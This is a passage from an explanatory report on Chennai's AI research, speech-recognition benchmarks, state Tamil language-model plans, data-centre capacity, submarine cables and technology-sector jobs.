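The evidence for Chennai as a research centre is stronger, because other people can download and test what its researchers produce. AI4Bharat, a laboratory at IIT Madras, makes open data sets and models for India's 22 constitutionally recognised languages. IIT Madras' *AI4Bharat* lists translation systems, speech recognisers and large collections of text and recordings among the laboratory's main contributions. Much of the money came from the central government, which granted the laboratory Rs 47 crore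 for work between March 2022 and March 2024, according to AI4Bharat's *Executive summary*. The grant was more than three times TNAIM's two-year budget.

Speech recognition matters for public services because many people find it easier to speak to a phone than to type in Tamil. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at IIT Madras and the company Josh Talks built to measure how well software recognises ordinary speech. The researchers paid people across the country to hold two-person conversations about everyday subjects, often over cheap phones and poor connections. The test has 536 hours of speech in 15 languages, including 53 hours of Tamil from 4,434 speakers in 37 districts.

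The researchers cut the recordings into short clips and removed those in the wrong language or with very poor sound. They then selected clips from each group of neighbouring districts in proportion to its population, favouring clips with rare words. Software produced a first transcript, a native speaker checked it, and other annotators reviewed it in six more rounds.

Speech recognition is usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the software adds many words. It can also count valid spellings as errors in Indian languages, where people spell the same word in different ways, especially English words written in a local script. To accept these spellings, Bhogale and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash list variants of each phrase and remove those that changed the meaning,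 then sent doubtful cases to human reviewers. One drawback is that a Google model helped to write the answer key for a test that includes Google models, although a model from the Indian company Sarvam still came first in 13 of the 15 languages.

In September 2026 AI4Bharat and Bodhan AI, an education technology centre that IIT Madras incubated, released a speech recogniser. In the model card for *Indic-Transcribe-core*, its developers report a Tamil error rate of 9.0% on the same benchmark. AI4Bharat's older model, IndicConformer, had 16.2%, so the new one makes about 44% fewer errors. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which introduces a competing model, provides a check using six other Tamil data sets. The table shows Tamil error rates in per cent, except where it gives an average.

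| Test | AI4Bharat | Sarvam | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of India, April 2026 paper | IndicConformer 19.9 | Sarvam Audio 14.2 | Gemini 3 Pro 15.7 |
| Voice of India, September model card | Indic-Transcribe-core 9.0, IndicConformer 16.2 | Saaras V3 9.1 | Gemini 3 Pro 21.1 (average of 15 languages) |
| Six data sets, *SraVaani 1.0* | IndicConformer 30.1 | Saaras V3 32.1 | Gemini 3 Flash 35.2 (on fewer data sets) |

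Figures from different rows are not comparable. IndicConformer has 19.9% in one account of Voice of India and 16.2% in the other, so the testing methods must have differed. The ranking also depends on the test. Sarvam's models beat IndicConformer on Voice of India but lose to it on the six other data sets, where SraVaani does best with 26.2%. In Tamil, the new AI4Bharat model leads Saaras V3 by one word in a thousand, too little to matter to a user.

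Among general-purpose models tested in April, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 64.2% in Tamil, which makes a transcript nearly useless, while Gemini 3 Pro did better than IIT Madras's specialised model of the time. IIT Madras had regained the lead by September, but Google has since replaced the Gemini 3 models, so that ranking may be out of date.

Voice of India is also the kind of data set that TNeGA said in 2020 it would need for finer DEEP-MAX scores. It breaks results down by district, sex, age and income, which is close to what the scorecard's parameter for regions and social groups requires. Its results show that speech recognisers get 55% to 65% of words wrong for migrants in Tamil Nadu who speak Chhattisgarhi, a language of central India. A department that bought a voice service for construction workers based on its Tamil score would miss this problem. There is no sign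 that TNeGA uses Voice of India.

### Models for classrooms, and who checks them

The speech recogniser is one of four models that Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat released together. The others translate, read text from images and speak text aloud. The Week's *New multi lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education* (2026) reports that schools, companies and government bodies can download the four models or use them online. A teacher could scan a science lesson in English, translate it into Tamil and have the software read it aloud to a pupil with poor sight.

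According to *Bodhan AI Releases Four Indic Models for OCR, Translation and Speech* (Sankrityayan, 2026), the developers trained the speech recogniser on 1.3 million hours of audio, some with human transcripts and some synthetic. For much of the rest, they adapted models published by foreign companies: Google's Gemma 4 for translation, Alibaba's Qwen for reading images and Meta's Llama for generating speech. This saves a university laboratory the cost of training from scratch, but the "Indian" models inherit strengths and faults from data their developers never saw.

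The translator scored 58.97 for similarity to reference translations of whole documents, compared with 31.93 for AI4Bharat's earlier system. However, the developers designed that test themselves and had not finished their evaluation with human readers. The speech recogniser takes at most 30 seconds of audio at a time and cannot yet transcribe live speech or separate overlapping speakers, so it suits recorded lessons better than a government helpline.

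IIT Madras also has a Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), whose *AI4Bharat* page names AI4Bharat as a collaborator. No evidence has come to light that the centre assesses AI systems for the state, though it would be a natural outside assessor because the state lacks expertise in scoring them. The 2020 policy leaves scoring to the buying department and TNeGA. The institute's known part in the state's current plans is its involvement in the Centres of Excellence and in a state AI data centre, on which its technology foundation, IITM Pravartak, signed an agreement with ELCOT in November 2026, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi (2026).

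### The state's Tamil language model

The state wants its own Tamil large language model. *Tamil Nadu steps up AI ambitions with Tamil-language model plans* (Shivakumar, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the AI department's secretary, Pradeep Yadav, described plans for Tamil-language AI tools and data sets. The government was still exploring the idea at that stage. By August it had assigned the model to TNAIM, but no size, budget or completion date had come to light by early December.

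The government would have to choose between adapting an existing model, which is cheaper, and training a new one. Tamil-LLaMA, for example, is adapted from Meta's Llama 2 and adds 16,000 Tamil tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A model with few Tamil tokens breaks each Tamil word into many small pieces, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Training a new model lets developers choose the tokens and the balance of languages from the start.

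A small team has already taken the second route. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) presents a model with 2.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Tamil makes up 58% of its training text. The model can also call other software to complete a task. Sarvam has trained much larger models, with up to 105 billion parameters, that cover all 22 recognised languages. A state model would need to offer something these lack, and the best candidate is data. The state's Tamil Virtual Academy has been digitising literature and manuscripts, and departments hold decades of official writing in Tamil. Publishing that material as an open data set would help every developer, even if the state never released its own model.

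IIT Madras is building a language model centred on the *Thirukkural*, the classical Tamil collection of couplets on virtue, wealth and love, according to Tamil Murasu's *திருக்குறள் சார்ந்த ஏஐ மாதிரி* (2026). It is unclear whether the model will form part of the state's plan.

The government's own use of AI has shown why quality in Tamil matters. In June 2026, officials found errors in promotional videos for the Singappenne Scheme, a state programme. The school education minister, Rajmohan, then announced that the Tamil Development Department must review all AI-generated videos, graphics and audio before release, according to ANI's *Tamil Nadu: AI Content Needs Tamil Dept Nod* (2026).

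This check differs from DEEP-MAX, the scorecard that rates a system before a department uses it. A video generator with excellent scores can still misspell a word on a poster, and a human reader would catch the mistake without test data or a formula. But human review works only while the volume is small and somebody can wait for approval. Reviewers could read the script of a two-minute film, but not every answer from a chatbot that thousands of people use at once. Language specialists may also approve a fluent sentence that gives the wrong income limit for a pension, unless the department that runs the scheme checks it too.

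## Data centres, submarine cables and the technology workforce

In mid-2026 Chennai had 18 data centres with 214 megawatts (MW) of working capacity, about 12% of India's total, according to the *India Data Center Market Overview* (2026) by the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield. Capacity here means the power a site can supply to its computers. Over 90% of Chennai's capacity is in Ambattur, an industrial estate from the 1960s on the northern side of the city, and Siruseri, an IT park at its southern edge.

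### Cables and landing stations

Data centres are concentrated in Chennai partly because international cables come ashore there. A landing station is the building where an undersea fibre-optic cable joins the network on land, and it houses the equipment that powers the cable's amplifiers on the seabed. ThePrint's *Inside Chennai's data centres. Fortresses of the AI era* (2026) describes a station in Siruseri owned by the Indian company Sify. Cables run underground from there to Sify's data centre, where customers can connect to them.

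Chennai has seven landing stations and two under construction, compared with 13 in Mumbai. One station can serve several cables. The main ones at Chennai include:

| Cable | Route from Chennai | Status |
|---|---|---|
| i2i | Singapore | In service since 2002 |
| Tata Indicom | Singapore | In service since 2004 |
| SEA-ME-WE 4 | South-East Asia, the Middle East and France | In service since 2005 |
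| Bay of Bengal Gateway | Malaysia, Sri Lanka, Mumbai and the Gulf | In service since 2016 |
| Chennai–Andaman and Nicobar | India's islands in the Bay of Bengal | In service since 2020 |
| SEA-ME-WE 6 | Singapore, the Middle East and France | Ashore since early 2025, opening unconfirmed |
| India Asia Xpress | Singapore, with branches to Malaysia and Thailand | Due after delays, opening unconfirmed |

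Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km a second. A cable from Chennai to Singapore is roughly 3,200 km long, so a message takes about 16 milliseconds each way. This short delay suits banks, video services and cloud companies with users on both sides of the Bay of Bengal.

The cables matter much less for AI training. Thousands of chips exchange results many times a second, but that traffic stays inside the building. The training data has to arrive only once, and a link of 100 gigabits a second could bring in 100 terabytes in just over two hours. Training may then run for weeks, and its speed depends on chips, electricity and cooling. People abroad need a cable to use the finished model, but text takes up little bandwidth.

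Chennai has other advantages for both kinds of work. Structure Research's *Chennai DCAI Report 2026* (2026) cites the city's skilled workers, relatively cheap property and supportive state policies. SIPCOT, the state agency that leases industrial land, sets aside plots for electricity substations beside the data-centre clusters. Customers are also nearby, including banks, which must keep payment data in India under a 2018 central bank order.

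### Capacity compared with Mumbai

Mumbai has more than four times Chennai's working data centre capacity. The table shows Cushman & Wakefield's figures for the first half of 2026. The vacancy rate covers colocation space, which operators rent to other companies.

| | Chennai | Mumbai | Hyderabad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 214 MW | 890 MW | 151 MW |
| Under construction | 55 MW | 281 MW | 42 MW |
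| Planned | 313 MW | 1,445 MW | 668 MW |
| Colocation vacancy | 26.7% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

If developers finish everything in the table, Hyderabad will have 861 MW and Chennai 582 MW. Hyderabad is far inland, so its growth suggests that being near submarine cables is not decisive for the newest data centres. Structure Research is more optimistic about Chennai, expecting it to pass 800 MW within five years.

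Chennai currently has spare data centre space. Colocation vacancy is about 42% in Siruseri and 12% in Ambattur. Cushman & Wakefield attributes the city's high vacancy rate to the amount of space opened recently, and expects cloud companies and firms that rent out AI chips to fill more of it.

Announced capacity is often larger than operating capacity because developers quote what a site could hold when complete. Sify's campus in Siruseri has a proposed capacity of 130 MW, more than the 104 MW operating in all of Siruseri. STT GDC India (2026) opened a campus there designed for 45 MW, with 7.2 MW in operation.

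### How much is fitted for AI chips

As of early December 2026, no figure had been found for the share of Chennai's data-centre capacity that holds AI chips. Operators call many sites "AI-ready", but the term describes the building rather than the machines in it. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so a 10-kilowatt rack could not run one at full load, while a 50-kilowatt rack could run three.

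Techno Digital's 36 MW site in Siruseri has racks across that range, according to IT Brief India's *Techno Digital opens USD $175m AI-ready hyperscale data centre in Chennai*. It has room for about 2,400 racks, an average of 15 kilowatts each, so only some of them could run at the top of that range.

The best-documented AI system in the city belongs to E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company. DSIJ's *Larsen & Toubro-Backed AI-Company Announces Procurement of NVIDIA B200 GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that E2E bought 1,024 B200 chips for Chennai. NVIDIA places E2E's cluster at a data centre owned by the engineering group Larsen & Toubro (L&T). E2E Networks' *E2E goes live with next-generation NVIDIA B200 cluster* says the cluster is now running but does not name the site. The servers would draw about 1.8 MW, less than 1% of the city's working data-centre capacity. AI's total share of that capacity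 is probably higher, since large cloud companies seldom publish which chips they keep in each building.

Larsen & Toubro (2026) announced in August that it would install a system about ten times as large, with 10,000 Nvidia B300 chips, at its Chennai campus for Together AI, an American cloud company. Outlook Business values the order at Rs 10,000 crore to Rs 15,000 crore. If B300 servers draw about as much power as B200 servers, the chips will need roughly 18 MW.

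India's 2026-27 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for cloud and AI companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres, which gives foreign companies such as Together AI a reason to do so from Chennai. Local start-ups will benefit from the machines in these data centres only if they can afford to rent computing time on them.

### The state's AI data centre and the Sarvam park

ELCOT and IITM Pravartak signed an agreement on a state AI data centre in November 2026 in the presence of the AI minister, Daily Thanthi reports. The centre's size, cost and opening date were not publicly known as of early December. ELCOT already runs the State Data Centre and a backup site for government departments. A centre with AI chips could let departments run models on medical or welfare records without sending the records to a private cloud. It is unclear whether TNAIV, the proposed commercial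 company, would be involved in the new centre.

The previous government's main AI project was a "sovereign AI park" with Sarvam, the Bengaluru company whose speech models compete with AI4Bharat's. "Sovereign" means that data, models and computers stay under the state's control. The government and Sarvam signed a memorandum on 13 January 2026 for an investment of Rs 10,000 crore and 1,000 jobs (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Tamil Nadu, Sarvam AI sign Rs 10,000 crore MoU*). Sarvam (2026) calls the park Digital Sangam and describes a 20 MW data centre, research laboratories and space for start-ups, with IIT Madras as a partner. Sarvam also promised an advice service for 7.9 million farm households and an AI helpline for citizens.

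In February, the central government's Press Information Bureau described the park as under development. No later reports of land, funding or construction had been found by early December, and there is no evidence that the project has begun. The government that signed the memorandum left office in May, but the project does not appear to have been cancelled.

Sarvam's parallel project in the eastern state of Odisha is further along. Entrepreneur India's *HCLTech To Set Up First AI Data Center in Odisha* (2026) reports that HCLTech committed in July to building a data centre there, with a planned outlay of Rs 14,257 crore, including state aid. Tamil Nadu's park has no known investor of that kind.

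The next table separates working projects from plans. It includes a data centre in Ambattur that the Singapore property group CapitaLand unveiled in October, according to Business Standard's *CapitaLand unveils Chennai data centre as Tamil Nadu deepens digital push* (2026).

| Project | Size | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equinix CN1, Siruseri | Over 30 MW | Operating since September 2025 |
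| STT GDC India, Siruseri | 45 MW when complete | 7.2 MW operating in February |
| Techno Digital, Siruseri | 36 MW | Open, share in use unknown |
| E2E Networks' cluster | 1,024 B200 chips | Operating |
| CapitaLand, Ambattur | Unknown | Unveiled in October |
| Iron Mountain, Ambattur | Unknown | Under construction in February |
| L&T's system for Together AI | 10,000 B300 chips | Ordered |
| State government AI data centre | Unknown | Memorandum signed |
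| Digital Sangam | 20 MW | Memorandum signed, no known construction |

### Incentives, power and water

ELCOT implements the Tamil Nadu Data Centre Policy of 2021, whose main benefits include faster approvals and cheaper renewable power. In India, a large user that buys electricity from a generator instead of the local utility pays the utility a cross-subsidy surcharge. This compensates the utility for losing a customer whose high tariff helps subsidise power for homes and farms. The policy proposed waiving up to 45% to 50% of that surcharge, ThePrint reports. It also proposed fully exempting renewable power from the "additional surcharge", which covers the utility's fixed costs. Cushman & Wakefield says the state's incentives apply to data centres that get at least 30% of their power from renewables.

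If the cross-subsidy surcharge were Rs 1.50 per kilowatt-hour, a site drawing a steady 10 MW would save about Rs 6.6 crore a year from a 50% waiver on all of the 87.6 million kilowatt-hours it used. The utility would lose the same amount, and its other customers or the state would have to cover it. The state planned to revise the policy in 2026, but no new text had been found by early December.

Data centres need a large enough grid connection as well as cheap power. The first phase of L&T's campus is designed for 250 MW, more than the combined capacity of all the data centres now operating in Chennai. But L&T says its power infrastructure is ready for 150 megavolt-amperes, which can deliver at most 150 MW, including the power needed for cooling. This is ample for Together AI's chips but not enough for the full first phase. Operators also keep diesel generators for power cuts, and Equinix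 has enough fuel to run at full load for up to 50 hours.

Water is the other constraint in Chennai, where the main reservoirs nearly ran dry in 2019. K. Senthil Raj, SIPCOT's managing director, told ThePrint that the agency supplies the city's industries with a million litres of treated sewage a day in place of groundwater. India's Economic Survey for 2025-26 estimates that a single AI-ready data centre can use up to 2 million litres of water a day.

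Raj's figure is probably too low, because Chennai's two large sewage-recycling plants can together produce about 90 million litres a day. But ten data centres at the Economic Survey's upper estimate would use more than a fifth of that output. Operators can choose cooling that evaporates less water, but it usually needs more electricity.

### Three kinds of technology employer

Data centres create few permanent jobs. Six to eight engineers per shift watch over Sify's campus from its control room, and the Sarvam memorandum works out at Rs 10 crore of investment per job. By contrast, companies in ELCOT's IT park at Sholinganallur, on the same southern road as Siruseri, provide about 74,000 jobs, according to the Tamil Nadu government. Its tenants include three kinds of employer:

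- IT services companies, such as Wipro, HCL Technologies and Cognizant, build and maintain software for clients. They charge by the hour or agree a fixed price, and must keep wages and other costs below that fee.
- Business process outsourcing companies, such as Sutherland, answer customers' calls, process claims and keep accounts. They may charge per worker, per hour or per item.
- Global capability centres, such as Ford's, do technology or business work for their own parent company. The parent pays the centre's costs, usually with a small margin for tax purposes.

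Who gains from AI depends partly on how contractors and capability centres earn money. Suppose a job that needed 100 programmers now needs 70. A contractor paid by the hour loses 30% of its revenue from that job. A contractor paid a fixed price keeps the savings until the client asks for a discount at renewal. A capability centre's parent company gets the savings itself, and can cut 30 posts or give those programmers other work.

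According to Deccan Chronicle, the state puts its IT exports at more than Rs 2.5 lakh crore (Rs 2.5 trillion) a year and the sector's direct and indirect jobs at more than 20 lakh (2 million). Both figures cover all IT work across the state, not only AI or Chennai. Direct jobs are on the sector's own payrolls, while indirect jobs usually include drivers, caterers, guards and others whose work depends on it. The published total combines the two, with no explanation of how the state counted them.

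Companies in ELCOT's eight parks reported 113,841 direct jobs and exports of Rs 33,268 crore in 2024-25, or about Rs 29 lakh per worker. At that ratio, exports of Rs 2.5 lakh crore would correspond to about 860,000 direct jobs, so more than half of the 2 million jobs would be indirect. This rough estimate leaves out people who serve Indian customers and assumes that the parks are typical.

### AI and entry-level work

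AI now does much of the work that these companies used to give to new recruits. In support centres, chatbots and voice agents answer routine questions and draft replies for staff who handle harder ones. In back offices, software reads invoices and insurance claims, copies the details into databases and flags mismatches. Coding agents write programs and tests, fix faults and convert old code into newer languages. People still check the results, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for failures, such as a software change that stops a bank's payments.

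The argument that AI will displace beginners starts from how IT services companies grew. They hired many graduates, trained them on simple tasks and charged clients for their time. If software does those tasks, companies have less reason to hire graduates, and young people lose the jobs in which they would have learned to do harder work.

Layoff figures would miss much of this. If a company with 10,000 staff loses 1,500 each year and hires 500 graduates instead of the usual 1,500, it shrinks by 1,000 in a year without dismissing anyone. Graduate intake is therefore a better early sign than layoffs.

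Tata Consultancy Services, a large employer in Chennai, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs worldwide, or 2% of its staff, mainly in middle and senior grades. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI productivity gains were the cause. Cognizant, another large employer in the city, planned to hire up to 20,000 graduates across the company that year. Neither figure is specific to Chennai, and a hiring plan is weaker evidence than a payroll count.

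Those who expect the sector to absorb the workers argue that cheaper software will lead companies to order more of it. Companies also need people to connect AI to old systems, prepare data and check the output. Capability centres may have an advantage in this work, since their staff know their parent company's products and records. But some of their growth could come from taking work back from outsourcing companies. If a bank moves 500 jobs from a Chennai contractor to its own centre in the city, the centre reports 500 new jobs even though total employment in Chennai has not changed.

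Local hiring promises are small compared with the existing workforce. The data company GWC Data.AI agreed with the state in August 2026 to recruit more than 1,000 AI and data professionals within 12 months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *GWC Data.AI To Create 1,000 AI Jobs In Tamil Nadu* (2026). The jobs are planned for Hosur, Dharmapuri, Salem and Tirupattur, not Chennai.

Public training concentrates on people who have not yet started work. The state-backed ICT Academy certified more than 31,000 students in 2024-25. Deccan Chronicle's *TN Ramps Up AI Drive With New Pacts* (2026) reports that the new government's plans also focus on colleges and young people. Such training may help graduates compete for a first job, but it offers little to a 40-year-old claims processor whose employer has automated the work.

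The evidence that AI displaces workers is stronger for beginners than for the workforce as a whole, because AI has largely taken over tasks that beginners did and many of the new jobs require experience. The state's incentives also favour experienced staff. Its 2024-25 budget offered new capability centres a subsidy for jobs paying more than Rs 1 lakh a month, covering 30% of pay in the first year and falling to 10% in the third. This threshold is several times what an IT services company typically pays new graduates, so a centre could collect the subsidy without hiring any.
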